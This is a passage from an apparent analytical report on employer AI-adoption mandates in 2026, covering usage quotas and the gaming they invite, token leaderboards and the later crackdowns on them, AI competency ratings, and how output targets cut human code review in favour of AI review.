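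The simplest lesson is to let the person who decides on pay see the quality of the work but not the usage log, as in Almog's more accurate group. Developers seem to want something similar. In a survey of 700 practitioners and managers for the software company Harness, 55% of developers said they would be more comfortable if reviews kept data for improvement separate from data on performance, according to IT Brew's *Developers fear performance evaluations based on AI data*.

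A serious objection is that if nobody sees the log, nobody will notice a claims officer who accepts every recommendation. Someone should read it, but that can be a person who checks decisions for errors and has no say over the officer's bonus. Managers can also reduce the stigma without counting anything. Almog points to a study by Grimon and Mills (2025) of child-protection workers, whose managers encouraged them to consult an AI tool in team meetings and trained them to recognise what they knew and the tool did not. People and tool together did better in that study, which is unusual in this field.

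### Ratings in performance reviews

Conductor, a digital-marketing company with roughly 250 to 300 employees, has given every employee an AI competency score from one to five since the start of 2026. Hindustan Times reported that a five goes to people who create systems that improve other people's work. The company also gives a holiday stipend worth several thousand dollars to whoever devises the most effective process using AI. *How Managers Weigh Employee AI Use in Performance Reviews* (Sweeney, 2026) quotes Joe Taylor, Conductor's head of revenue development, describing a scale that runs from "does not demonstrate" to "role model". Managers judge how effectively employees use AI, find new uses for it and champion it, rather than focusing on how many times a day they open a tool. Employees also rate themselves and can dispute the result.

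This avoids the worst fault of a quota, because pointless queries earn no credit. It also rewards people for sharing what they have learned. But the top score is much easier to reach in some jobs than in others. An engineer can build a tool for the sales team, but a salesperson with a full list of calls may lack the time or access to build one. "Championing" is an even riskier criterion. An employee who tests a tool carefully and concludes that it does the job badly has helped the company, but may look less committed than an enthusiast who hasn't checked.

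Any such rating depends on what managers can see. In the Singapore survey, 63% of leaders said it had become harder to tell what an employee had contributed personally. A rating can also push staff to use AI for work it doesn't suit, which is why Duolingo dropped its own. If AI improves someone's work, an ordinary review should already reward that.

Other employers have tried to tie the rating to results or judgement. Omnisend, a marketing-software company, offers outstanding AI users a raise of 2% to 4%, based on the time and money they save, the results of their AI workflows and how widely colleagues adopt them. Each manager decides who qualifies, and the raise comes on top of the normal salary review, according to Fortune (2026). Shuhua Sun, a management scholar at Tulane University, described to Sweeney a media company whose managers ask whether the approach to an AI project was reasonable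 and whether the employee tested the assumptions behind it, regardless of whether the project succeeded. That seems the fairest method, provided that a well-argued decision not to use AI can earn the top rating.

AI use can affect promotions even when it is left out of formal reviews. At Amazon Web Services, it is not part of reviews, but managers consider who is "all-in on AI" when deciding on promotions, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in an article carried by Hindustan Times. Staff can at least read and dispute Conductor's criteria.

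### Matching the requirement to the problem

The right choice depends on why staff aren't using the tool. If they lack access or fear that using AI looks like cheating, a quota won't solve the problem. If they have tried it only on unimportant work, a compulsory trial is the best-supported remedy, and it is temporary. More permanent requirements need stronger justification because people adapt to them.

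| Requirement | What it measures | What it can achieve | How it typically fails | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access with training | Log-ins and attendance | Willing staff learn, and some doubters come round | Sceptics stay away | By default, and before anything stronger |
| Compulsory trial | Results with and without the tool | Staff and employer get a fair test | Staff go through the motions, or see no clear result | Staff distrust a tool they have barely tried |
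| Usage quota | Queries, tokens or hours | People start using the tool | Gaming | Briefly, to get past a slow start |
| Output target | Finished work | Staff choose when AI helps | Quality and checking suffer | Good measures of quality exist |
| Rating in reviews | A manager's judgement of AI skill | Staff share useful methods | It rewards enthusiasm and favours some jobs | AI skill is central to the job and the criteria credit good reasons not to use it |

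## Usage quotas and how staff meet them

A usage quota can get people to open an AI tool they would otherwise have ignored, but it also gives them a reason to send prompts they have no use for. The Chinese medical-device company that required 200 queries a month, and later 100, provides the best evidence on both effects because researchers could read every query. Outsiders know about token counts at American technology firms mostly from leaks, anonymous engineers and company statements.

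### Why a count invites gaming

The general problem is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made a similar point about monetary policy in the 1970s. The usual wording is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", which Roytburg (2026) applied to Amazon's AI counts in *‘That doesn't sound very healthy’*. If staff gain nothing by sending queries, a person who sends many probably finds the tool useful. Once a bonus or a fine depends on the number, a high count may only mean that the person wanted to get the bonus or avoid the fine.

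Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out how such a reward affects the rest of a job. In their model, an employee divides effort between several activities, and the employer can measure only some of them. Take the simplest case, with one activity of each kind. The employee earns b for each unit of effort m on the measured activity and nothing extra for effort u on the unmeasured one. The employee's payoff is then

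wage + bm − C(m + u)

where C is the cost to the employee of the total effort. An hour costs the same wherever it goes. Without a bonus, the employee has no reason to favour either activity and may as well divide the time as the employer asks. With any bonus at all, moving an hour from the unmeasured activity to the measured one raises pay at no cost, so the employee does best to drop the unmeasured activity entirely. If the firm badly needs that activity, it may do better to pay a flat wage. The same reasoning lies behind the worry that teachers will neglect whatever a test leaves out if their pay depends on test scores.

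An employer can easily count AI queries, but it can't easily measure whether someone chose a suitable task for the tool or checked the answer properly. Most people take some pride in their work and won't behave as mechanically as the employee in the model, but the bonus still gives them the same incentive.

Staff can stop sending queries once they meet a quota, whereas a bonus for every query rewards them for continuing. Suppose an employee has 70 useful queries a month. To meet a quota of 200, they must add 130 filler queries, sent only to raise the count. To meet a quota of 100, they must add 30. The lower quota halves the company's usage figures without reducing the employee's useful queries. Someone with 230 useful queries can ignore both quotas. A quota therefore draws the most filler from the people with the least use for the tool, who may be the people the employer wanted to reach.

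Filler also takes little time, about 43 minutes for 130 entries at 20 seconds each. The medical-device company fined repeat offenders about 2% of average monthly pay, or more than three hours' wages, so an employee facing the fine was much better off typing filler.

### What employees did under a quota of 200

*When Less Is More*, by Jie Gong, Jiayi Hou and colleagues at the University of Hong Kong, covers sales, research, technical and administrative staff at the company's branches across China. The AI assistant drew on the company's technical documents, customer records and regulatory files. With it, a salesperson could prepare for a hospital visit in about 10 minutes instead of 40 to 60, but only 14.8% of employees tried it in March 2025, when its use was optional.

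The quota, which carried warnings and fines, took effect on March 31. By the end of April, 46% of employees had sent the assistant at least one query. By the end of June, 59.1% had, which left about two in five who had never tried it.

Employees who did use the AI mostly stopped once they met the quota. Of those who sent any queries in a month, 12% sent exactly 200 and 95% sent no more than 220. They also tended to send their queries late in the month. Each workday in the first half accounted for about 3% of the month's queries, while each of the last few workdays accounted for 7–8%.

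Gong and colleagues also had the text of every query, and found that 31% of queries under the quota of 200 were repeated or off-task. They counted a query as repeated if it exactly matched one the same employee had sent earlier that month. To identify off-task queries, they had a language model judge whether each query was related to the sender's job. The off-task examples they gave the model include a request for a groom's wedding speech and a question about whether an air fryer destroys the omega-3 in fish. Three people sorted a random sample of 1,000 queries by hand, and the model usually agreed with the majority.

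### What changed when the quota fell to 100

Branches told headquarters that staff found the quota of 200 queries a month time-consuming and hard to reach. Headquarters halved it in July 2025 without looking at the queries staff had sent. It announced the cut in a memo, which some branches treated as binding and others as a guideline that needed confirmation. Of the 42 branches in the main analysis, 19 switched in July, eight more by December, and 15 kept the old quota throughout. The assistant's screen showed employees their running total but not the quota, so they relied on their branch to tell them about the change.

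Because of these delays, Gong and colleagues could compare branches that had already switched with branches that still required 200. Their estimates are monthly averages per employee, including those who sent no queries.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of the lower quota | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All queries | −28.7 | −42.9 to −16.9 |
| Repeated or off-task queries | −26.0 | −33.1 to −19.0 |
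| Other, work-related queries | −2.7 | −14.2 to +7.5 |
| Sales (sales staff only) | +7% | about +1% to +14% |

Total use fell by 30% of its average level, and about nine-tenths of the fall was in repeated or off-task queries. The most job-specific queries, which named a particular product and a particular customer, dataset or situation, had numbered roughly 12 to 15 a month before the cut and rose by 11.5 a month. Since total work-related use hardly changed, people seem to have replaced vague work questions with more specific ones.

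The lower quota doesn't seem to have discouraged newcomers either. First-time use rose briefly when a branch switched to it, perhaps because people who thought they couldn't reach 200 were willing to try for 100.

Some staff still gamed the lower quota. Under it, 11% of active users sent exactly 100 queries, and 18% of all queries were still repeated or off-task. But a quarter of active users sent more than 110 queries, whereas only 5% had sent more than 220 under the old quota.

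### How strong the evidence is

The quota of 200 took effect at every branch on the same day, so there is no comparison group for the rise in first use. The assistant was only a month old, and some employees would surely have tried it later in the spring without a quota. But first use jumped suddenly in April, which makes the quota the most likely cause of most of the rise. The jump doesn't show whether training or a short compulsory trial would have worked as well.

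The evidence on the cut is much better, although local HR teams chose when to switch, and not at random. Before the cut, employees in the branches that later switched averaged 88 queries a month, against 67 in those that never did. With so few branches, that gap could easily be due to chance. Use and sales followed similar trends in both sets of branches until the switch. Gong and colleagues also shuffled the switching dates among branches 1,000 times. The effects estimated from the shuffled dates centred on zero, and the real estimates for total queries, filler and sales lay far outside their usual range.

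The sales result deserves more caution. It comes from more than 500 salespeople, but they work in only eight branches. The estimate stays much the same when any one branch is dropped. However, the time saved is hard to reconcile with a 7% gain. Seven per cent of a working month is about 12 hours, and salespeople sent only about 28 fewer repeated or off-task queries. If sales rise in proportion to selling time, each of those queries would have had to waste about 25 minutes to explain the gain.

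The study's correlations also suggest a smaller effect. Each extra repeated or off-task query is associated with about 0.025% lower sales, so 28 fewer such queries would predict a gain of about 0.7%, a tenth of the estimate. The rest may come from better use of the tool, or from fewer interruptions at the end of the month, when salespeople may be trying to close orders. It could also come from other changes the branches made at the same time, since a manager who quickly relaxes an unpopular rule may well be making other sensible improvements.

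The 31% figure probably understates the amount of filler. The repetition test missed employees who changed one word in a repeated query. The language model also had instructions to accept a single technical term as clearly work-related if it belonged to the sender's field. Someone who typed the names of 200 products could therefore have had every query counted as work. A few errors overstate the amount of filler, since people sometimes repeat a question to get a better answer, but these are unlikely to matter as much.

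A rough calculation suggests that people sent filler that looked like work. An employee who sent 200 queries, with the average share of visible filler, sent 138 that looked genuine. If most people had wanted to ask those 138 questions, most would still have sent well over 100 after the cut, but only a quarter sent more than 110.

The small average change in work-related queries also combines two opposite changes. Employees who had come close to 200 queries in at least one month cut their total by about 59, of which 20 were non-repeated and work-related. Everyone else sent about 13 fewer repeated or off-task queries and 14 more work-related ones. The 20 lost queries may have been filler written to look like work, or some may have been useful questions that people asked only because the quota made them look for something to ask, in which case the cut was a real loss. Gong and colleagues can't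 tell, because they know what employees asked but not whether employees used the answers.

### Leaderboards and a shared bonus

A leaderboard sets no target at which staff can stop, because each person's rank depends on what everyone else does. A Meta employee built one called "Claudeonomics", which covered the company's more than 85,000 staff, listed the 250 heaviest users and awarded titles such as "Token Legend". Munis (2026), in *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete*, reports that staff used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. The top user used 281 billion, which Munis estimates would cost about $1.4 million at the lowest list price for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Meta probably paid much less than list price.

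The leaderboard disappeared in April 2026, two days after The Information, a technology news site, reported on it. Meta said the employee had taken it down without being asked. Meta also had an official token dashboard for software engineers, so it was counting their use separately from the leaderboard.

Gergely Orosz, in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, interviewed developers about how they raised their measured AI use. Some at Meta ran an AI agent that consumed huge numbers of tokens and produced almost nothing. A Microsoft engineer asked an AI tool questions that the documentation already answered, although this took ten times as long as reading it, and had the tool build throwaway prototypes of features that nobody planned to release. The engineer didn't care about topping the leaderboard and only feared being seen as using too little AI.

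At Salesforce, a widget showed engineers their own spending beside an expected minimum of $170 a month across two coding tools. They could also look up what any colleague had spent, and many aimed for slightly more than the average. If everyone does this, the average keeps rising, even if nobody is trying to spend the most. For example, if the average starts at $170 a month and every engineer spends 5% more each month than the previous month's average, spending per person passes $300 a month within a year.

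These accounts come from a few anonymous engineers, so they show how people game a token count but not how many do. One Meta engineer suspected that the company wanted heavy use so it could train its next coding model on the records, but Orosz offers no other evidence for this.

Amazon's leaderboard, KiroRank, ranked staff by their activity on Kiro, the company's AI platform for developers. Amazon also wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week. In May 2026, employees told the Financial Times that colleagues were using an in-house agent builder called MeshClaw on needless tasks to raise their token counts. Assuring staff that their counts won't affect performance reviews does little if they think their boss can see them. Amazon had given that assurance, but one employee said "managers are looking at it", according to The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees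 game internal AI leaderboards*.

Amazon shut KiroRank down later that month. The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks* reports that senior vice-president Dave Treadwell told staff that KiroRank's creators meant well but that it had led to extra costs. Mint's *Amazon tells staff to stop using AI just to use AI* quotes an Amazon spokesperson's description of it as an informal project by employees. That may be true of the ranking, but the company set the 80% target.

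Employees at Shoosmiths, the British law firm with the £1 million bonus for a million prompts, had no personal quota and much less to gain from filler. An equal split among 1,200 staff would have given each about £830, however many prompts they sent. Each prompt brought the firm a millionth of the way to its target, so it was worth less than a tenth of a penny to the sender. A shared target doesn't prevent filler, because colleagues can still press each other to contribute, and a few enthusiasts can send most of the prompts.

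Chief executive David Jackson said that in the first year the firm was "less concerned about what they did with it", according to The Irish Times. The firm will pay the next bonus if staff gain enough accreditations in a tiered training scheme. An accreditation is probably harder to fake than a prompt, though it doesn't show that anyone's legal work has improved.

### The retreat from counting in 2026

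Employers had a strong financial reason to stop rewarding heavy use. Uber's chief technology officer said the company had spent its annual budget for Claude Code by April, and its chief operating officer said productivity had not risen in line with the spending. ITPro's *Microsoft has joined the growing list of companies cracking down on ‘tokenmaxxing’* reported that Uber had capped each employee at $1,500 a month by June. "Tokenmaxxing" is the popular name for running up token counts. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reported that AT&T began limiting some employees' access to GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant.

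In February, Accenture made "regular adoption" of AI a condition of promotion for some senior staff. In June, it told employees to use AI less for basic tasks. Managers there who wanted promotion now had reason to log in often but do little with the tools.

Microsoft followed in August. The Indian Express' *Why Microsoft is cracking down on ‘tokenmaxxing’ despite strong earnings* quotes a leaked memo in which Jay Parikh, who runs Microsoft's CoreAI division, told staff that "tokenmaxxing is not what we are optimizing for". Every division was to have a token budget, and an OpenAI model replaced Anthropic's more expensive ones as the default for internal use. Microsoft declined to comment on the memo.

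A cap stops the worst waste, but it limits use regardless of its value. An engineer who reaches it on the 20th may have to abandon a useful task, while a colleague who is under it can still spend tokens on a prototype that will be thrown away. Shopify does more to separate useful spending from waste. Its head of engineering, Farhan Thawar, told Orosz that the company had renamed its token leaderboard a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition. If an employee's spending suddenly jumps, software cuts it off until the employee confirms that it was deliberate. Thawar also asks the heaviest users what they are building.

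*Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (Tilo, 2026) reports that Amazon called token use and tool adoption "deeply flawed" metrics in a memo to its software engineers. The memo circulated in September, and Amazon published it in October. In it, the company also argued that these metrics had correlated well with the results that matter, and told staff they could still use them with care.

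That correlation is a weak defence. Stronger teams may take up new tools sooner, as the early adopters did at the software company that set a doubling target. A correlation from a period when the counts mattered little may also disappear once careers depend on those counts, as Goodhart's law predicts.

The memo's practical advice is better. Managers should find out why teams in the bottom tenth for AI use don't use it more, and check whether teams in the top tenth deliver more. Engineers whose work doesn't benefit from AI should document the reasons, and the memo calls such a result "a finding, not a failing", according to The Indian Express' *Amazon discourages employees from ‘tokenmaxxing’ as AI usage drives up costs*.

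Defenders of counting AI use accept that people game the count and think the waste is worth paying for. May Habib, who runs Writer, a company that sells AI, called adoption "existential". One of Habib's employees used nearly 11 billion tokens in March 2026, worth more than $50,000. Habib admitted that staff can manipulate the metric and that some of the use is worthless, but said that this was fine, according to Infobae's *Amazon le pidió a sus ingenieros que dejen de usar tanta IA* (2026). Gil Luria, a technology analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, worried about Amazon's incentives but told Roytburg that most people won't try something new without an incentive.

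Conaway (2026), in *Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing*, accepts that a leaderboard can get hesitant developers to experiment and can show whose methods are worth copying. Conaway works at DORA, a research programme on software teams, which found that about 30% of developers have little or no trust in AI output. But a leaderboard also gives the best users a reason to keep their methods to themselves, and Conaway cites reports that some do. Conaway would rather measure token use by team, application or type of task than rank individuals.

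First use roughly quadrupled at the medical-device company after the quota began, which gives Habib and Luria's argument some support. But their argument only justifies counting use until people have tried the tool. The three-week trial at the Chinese education company got sceptical salespeople to use an algorithm on real work, which a quota can't guarantee.

*From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* (2026) proposes paying for results instead. Employees would receive a share of the value of work their employer has verified and pay a penalty for defective work, so they would gain nothing from using extra tokens. The case for this scheme is theoretical. It depends on the employer being able to verify the value of each piece of work, and many employers count tokens because they can't do that.

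### Warning signs in the usage log

A manager who already has a quota can look for gaming without special software by plotting how many employees reached each monthly total. The clearest sign is a spike at the quota with few people beyond it, because useful work doesn't naturally stop at exactly 200. If the quota changes and the spike moves with it, as it did at the medical-device company, the quota is almost certainly the cause.

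People don't always stop at a minimum. IBM once set a target of 40 hours of training a year, when employees averaged 31. The average later reached 87, and IBM dropped the target. With an average that high, most employees probably didn't stop at 40.

A surge at the end of the month is harder to interpret, because accountants and salespeople may have more real work then. An employer can compare the pattern with the months before the quota, or with similar staff who don't have one. If use was level before and now doubles in the last week, people are probably catching up on their quota. Moving one team's deadline to the middle of the month would be a stronger test, since only use meant just to meet the quota should move with it.

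Repeated prompts are the sign of filler that is easiest both to find and to hide. A spreadsheet can count exact duplicates, but someone has to read a sample of prompts to notice the same question with one word changed, or a string of product names with no question. That reader should ask the employee about a repeated prompt before treating it as filler, because the employee may just have been unhappy with the first answer.

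## Output targets and the decline of human checking

Staff under an output target have little reason to send filler prompts, but they have a reason to rush the checks before work counts as finished. In software, the main check is code review, in which a colleague reads a pull request before anyone merges it. The best evidence of how a target can affect review comes from the software company that in June 2025 ordered its engineers to double their merged pull requests.

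### How output doubled

The company sells customer-support software to other businesses. It put no limit on AI licences or tokens, and many of its code repositories were new. He and colleagues therefore treat its results as an upper bound on what a typical employer could expect. They studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, and had logs of when each developer used the two main coding tools. Their estimates cover the 564 developers who were active in at least three months, of whom 451 took up AI and 113 never did.

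Between January and April 2025, before the order, the average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month. In April 2026, ten months after it, the average was 44.3, or 2.09 times as many. The company's own measure, merged pull requests per engineer, rose by a factor of 2.31 when idle months are included. Changes in staff don't explain the rise, since the 246 developers who were active throughout increased their output by a factor of 2.3.

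Taking up AI raised output by about 44% in repositories created since 2022. The estimate for older repositories was 12%, which could easily be chance. Junior and senior engineers gained by similar amounts. Managers gained most, at about 86%, perhaps because AI let people who had shipped little code contribute more. An employer whose software is mostly old should expect less from a target like this.

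### Why the order gets little of the credit

He and colleagues estimate that developers' output changed by about 10% when they were ordered to use AI, but this change disappears after accounting for how much each developer had used it. By contrast, output rose by about 12% when a developer first used AI, and then kept rising.

To measure the later rise, they counted the lines of code that AI had written for each developer up to the previous month. Their preferred model multiplies a developer's output by

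e^(0.11 + 0.025 × ln(1 + L))

where L is that running total of lines. The 0.11 is the jump at first use. The second term means that each doubling of L goes with about 1.7% more pull requests. At the level of use in April 2026, the exponent comes to 0.38 and the multiplier to 1.46.

They prefer 1.46 to the raw 2.09 because it comes from a strict month-by-month staggered comparison, which removes anything that raised everyone's output at once, such as the order, a holiday ending or a better AI model. Without the monthly comparison, the estimate is 1.72. The strict version may remove too much, because a new AI model that helps every user at once looks like a background change.

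The size of the effect remains uncertain. Two other methods, which compare people who have started using AI only with people who haven't yet, put the average effect of starting at 14% and 18%, but neither estimate is statistically significant at the 5% level. The simplest model gives 42%. These averages mix new users with experienced ones, so they should be lower than the gain in April 2026. Even so, an employer shouldn't treat 1.46 as exact when planning.

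He and colleagues attribute most of the gain to accumulated use, but they call the link an association. Productive developers also accumulate more AI-written lines, so high output may partly cause high use. The formula also doesn't establish that the gain took months of practice. Their figures imply that a typical user had accumulated roughly 60,000 AI-written lines by April 2026, but because the formula is logarithmic, half of the gain from accumulated use comes from about the first 250 lines, which a coding agent can write in an afternoon.

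AI models also improved during the same months. In month-by-month estimates, the gain was 1.51 times after three months of use, 1.55 after six and 1.99 after nine. For people who started soon after the order, the ninth month fell in spring 2026, after Anthropic had released two much stronger models. The researchers tried to isolate the effect of new models but couldn't. When they tested a made-up release in August 2025, it appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones.

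Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, credit better models instead. They followed developers who took up Claude Code within three weeks of its launch. The gain in coding activity shrank and levelled off for several months, then rose sharply when a stronger model, Opus 4.5, came out. Early users of an autocomplete tool whose model stayed the same showed no such rise. The Claude Code users were also gaining experience, so the argument depends on the timing of the jump, but practice alone would probably have produced a steadier climb. If Demirer and colleagues are right, an employer can get much of the later gain by keeping its tools up to date, whatever it demands of staff.

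The order may still have had an indirect effect. Most developers started using Claude Code in a wave that followed it, and some might otherwise have waited, though nobody can tell how many.

### Whether the extra work was real

A developer can raise their pull request count without AI by splitting one change into five. If many people had done so in response to the order, output should have jumped soon afterwards among both users and non-users of AI, but it didn't. Splitting should also have made pull requests smaller, but the median grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%.

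He and colleagues also checked whether developers had padded their pull request counts with routine maintenance. By their estimate, pull requests for new features rose 2.1-fold and those for bug fixes 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. The average developer was also active on more days, 15.2 a month instead of 14.1, but the extra days account for at most a fifth of the gain in pull requests.

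These checks make widespread gaming unlikely, but the check on pull request size is weaker than it looks. AI writes long code quickly, so someone could split a task in three and still end up with longer pull requests than before. The rise in bug fixes, from about 14% of pull requests to about 20% on these estimates, is also ambiguous. The extra fixes may be overdue repairs to old code or repairs to faults that AI had just introduced. He and his colleagues couldn't tell which because they had no access to the company's issue tracker.

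### What happened to review

The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, partly because the company had more active developers. The number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so the average load per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a person wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

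These percentages understate the change because they apply to a much larger total. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 in April 2026:

| Review by someone other than the author | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A person reviewed it without commenting | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

Pull requests without human review rose ninefold, but the number that people commented on also rose, from 39 to 65. There were 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the average per reviewer rose by only about 11%. This fits the finding that the median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled.

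The starting figures may not all come from the same months. The 3.1-fold rise uses January to April 2025 as its baseline, but He and colleagues give no dates for the 89% and 39%. This hardly affects the main result, because the 99 depends only on the growth in volume and the final share. Even if human review had covered just 80% of pull requests in early 2025, the number without it would have risen from 20 to 99. The comment figures depend more on the starting share. The share of merged pull requests with a written comment peaked at about 48% before the order. If 48% were the starting share, the number with comments would have grown by only about a third, more slowly than the number of reviewers.

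Of the 99 pull requests without a human review, at most 50 had no automated review either, since 16% of all 310 pull requests had none. The other 49 or more had only an AI review. The author could still have read the code in all 99 cases, but no second person reviewed it.

Reviewers weren't especially lenient towards AI's code. Among pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-authored were just as likely as the rest to get a human review, and took about 20% longer to merge after the first one. The whole review queue was under strain. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of pull requests that received a written comment took at least 63 hours from start to finish. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. The company kept up by sending fewer pull requests through that queue.

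### What the stable quality figures leave out

The share of pull requests that people merged fell only from 91% to 85%, and the share that undid earlier work (reverts) fell slightly. In the two weeks after merging an AI-authored pull request, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository. If the loss of human review had let through much more broken code, at least one of these figures should have worsened substantially.

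The merge rate is the weakest of the three. A company that approved every change would have a perfect merge rate. Reverts are more informative, but someone has to notice a fault, trace it to a particular change and decide to undo the change rather than patch it. With fewer people reading the code, that may take longer. A security hole can sit unnoticed for years, and people rarely revert a change just because it duplicates an existing function.

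The share of changes that are reverted can also fall while the number of reverts rises. He and colleagues estimate that reverts per developer rose 40% while all pull requests rose 80%. Customers notice how many faults reach them, not what fraction of changes were faulty. The test of follow-up fixes also counts only repairs by the same author within two weeks, so it misses repairs made by colleagues or made later.

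### Whether automated review is a loss of judgement

The case for moving review to AI is strongest where human review was never very good. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested AI reviewers on bugs that people had confirmed and fixed. They gave each reviewer the pull request that had introduced the bug, without saying that it contained one. In open-source projects, counting only its top five comments, the best reviewer named 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught before merging and 64.2% of those that people found only afterwards.

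Automated review caught 64.2% of the bugs that human reviewers had missed, which is a good argument for adding it. But it caught only 79.6% of the bugs that people had found, so about one in five of those would have escaped without a human reviewer, which is a reason to keep one. The test doesn't measure how many false alarms developers had to read.

AI reviewers performed up to 25.5% worse on a large company's private code, where more of the bugs required knowledge of the wider project. They also struggled with large pull requests that mixed several kinds of change. On open-source code, the best AI reviewer found 47.7% of all bugs with a model from February 2026 and 71.9% with one from July. The company with the doubling target had moved much of its review to AI by April, when its records end, while even the best AI reviewers still missed about half of such bugs. It lost less where a human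 reviewer would have quickly approved the code without reading it.

Meta took a more deliberate approach after its developers' monthly output of code changes rose by 51% in a year and the share that colleagues reviewed within 24 hours fell. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's system, RADAR. It checks who or what wrote a change and whether that source qualifies. A model then scores the change's risk of causing a failure in live service. By default, a human-written change must be among the safest 5% to qualify, but changes from AI tasks with a good safety record need only be among the safest 50%. An AI reviewer must also rate its confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher and find only safe kinds of edit, such as removing unused code. If the change also passes the automated tests, RADAR can merge it without human review. Riskier changes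 go to a person.

RADAR has merged more than 331,000 changes. The changes it reviewed had a third of the revert rate and a fiftieth of the incident rate of other changes. This is weak evidence of whether AI reviews as well as people do, because RADAR takes changes that already looked safe. In an example from Adams and colleagues, flagging the riskiest 10% of changes catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The flagged changes then have 6 times the average incident rate and the rest have 0.44 times the average, a 13.5-fold gap that would exist even if every change got an equally good review. A fair test would randomly assign similar low-risk changes to RADAR or to people.

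Meta decided in advance which changes could skip human review, and it can pause the system for any type of change that causes trouble. He et al. mention no similar sorting by risk at the company with the doubling target, though it began to approve some pull requests automatically late in the period. How much code people read there seems to have depended mainly on how much time they had. Moving low-risk changes to AI is a sound way to save reviewers' time if someone has chosen those changes and checks the results. When review lapses because the queue is too long, the company loses human judgement without having decided which changes didn't need it.

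Attention can also fade with familiarity. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' pull requests in open-source projects during 2025. Between the first tenth of their reviews and the last tenth, their approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4% and their comments per review fell from 1.01 to 0.79. Over the same months, the approval rate for human-written pull requests in those projects fell.

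Yu and colleagues lean towards habituation as the explanation, partly because the reviewers who became more approving also commented less. But better code would also reduce comments, because reviewers comment mostly when they find something wrong. The agents received updates that year, and Yu and colleagues had no measure of the quality of the agents' code.

Other open-source evidence points the opposite way. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that more than half of merged agent pull requests had no human review in mid-2025, but that this fell to about 14% by early 2026, about the same as for human-written ones. They warn that such results depend on definitions. Agents' code gets more independent review than human code if the developer who set the agent to work counts as a reviewer, but less if that developer counts as the author.

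*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers open-source projects in AI research. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI, and the rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for those that did. The gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for it. The review rate fell below 30% for the most heavily automated group, which the paper calls "fleet operators". Heavy use of AI therefore tends to reduce review where a few people submit more than their colleagues can read, but the reduction isn't inevitable.

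### What reviewers report

For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company and surveyed 2,590 more in July and August 2026. They put many of the survey questions to only a few hundred respondents, asking them to compare the present with the time before AI-assisted coding.

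Some of the answers suggest that reviewers were reallocating their attention sensibly. Seventy-one per cent said their reviewing had shifted towards higher-level matters such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. Human judgement is most useful on these matters if AI catches the small errors. Pull request descriptions had also improved, with 47% saying they lacked needed context less often and 20% saying more often.

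But 47% of respondents said they more often reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to, while 19% said they did so less often. Pressure to review faster had grown for 42% and eased for 13%. One interviewee said of authors, "they want an approval, they don't want a review". Another complained that leaders expect AI to finish a job in 40 minutes and don't include reviewing in the estimate. A third mentioned a need to merge three pull requests a week, a number that may carry more weight in performance reviews. Targets like these reward authors for merging but give reviewers nothing for reading carefully, as the incentive model for unmeasured work predicts.

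Forty-nine percent of respondents said that authors were more often unable to explain or justify a change, and 26% said less often. If any of the 99 pull requests without human review contained code that its author didn't understand, then nobody understood that code.

Automated review was nearly universal at this company. Of those asked, 78% said it had improved the quality of their reviewing and 68% said it had improved the speed. But people who used AI to review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with the volume than those who did not, probably because people with the longest queues had the most reason to try it. After relying on AI, 46% worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient.

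Reviewing code also teaches people. Sixty-two per cent of respondents said their exchanges with authors felt less like mentoring, and 19% disagreed. A bug-finding test can't measure that loss, which may not matter for years, until a company needs senior engineers who understand its software.

The survey is limited because only 9% of the people invited gave usable answers, all of them worked at one company, and they relied on memory. More respondents said it had become rarer for authors to ignore their comments than said it had become more common. The interviewees, most of them chosen for their heavy reviewing load, had complained that it was becoming more common. The burden probably falls hardest on a minority who do much of the reviewing.

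### More code, but few more releases

Even an honest increase in pull requests may benefit customers much less than managers would expect from the count. A pull request usually contains one or more commits, which are saved sets of related changes. Demirer and colleagues studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site that hosts software projects, and matched each person who started using an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. They estimated the tools' effect at successive stages of the work, from lines of code to published releases.

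| Stage | Effect of autocomplete | Further effect of agents that work alongside the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

Adding agents that work on their own brings the total gain in commits to about 180%. Releases rose by only about 30%.

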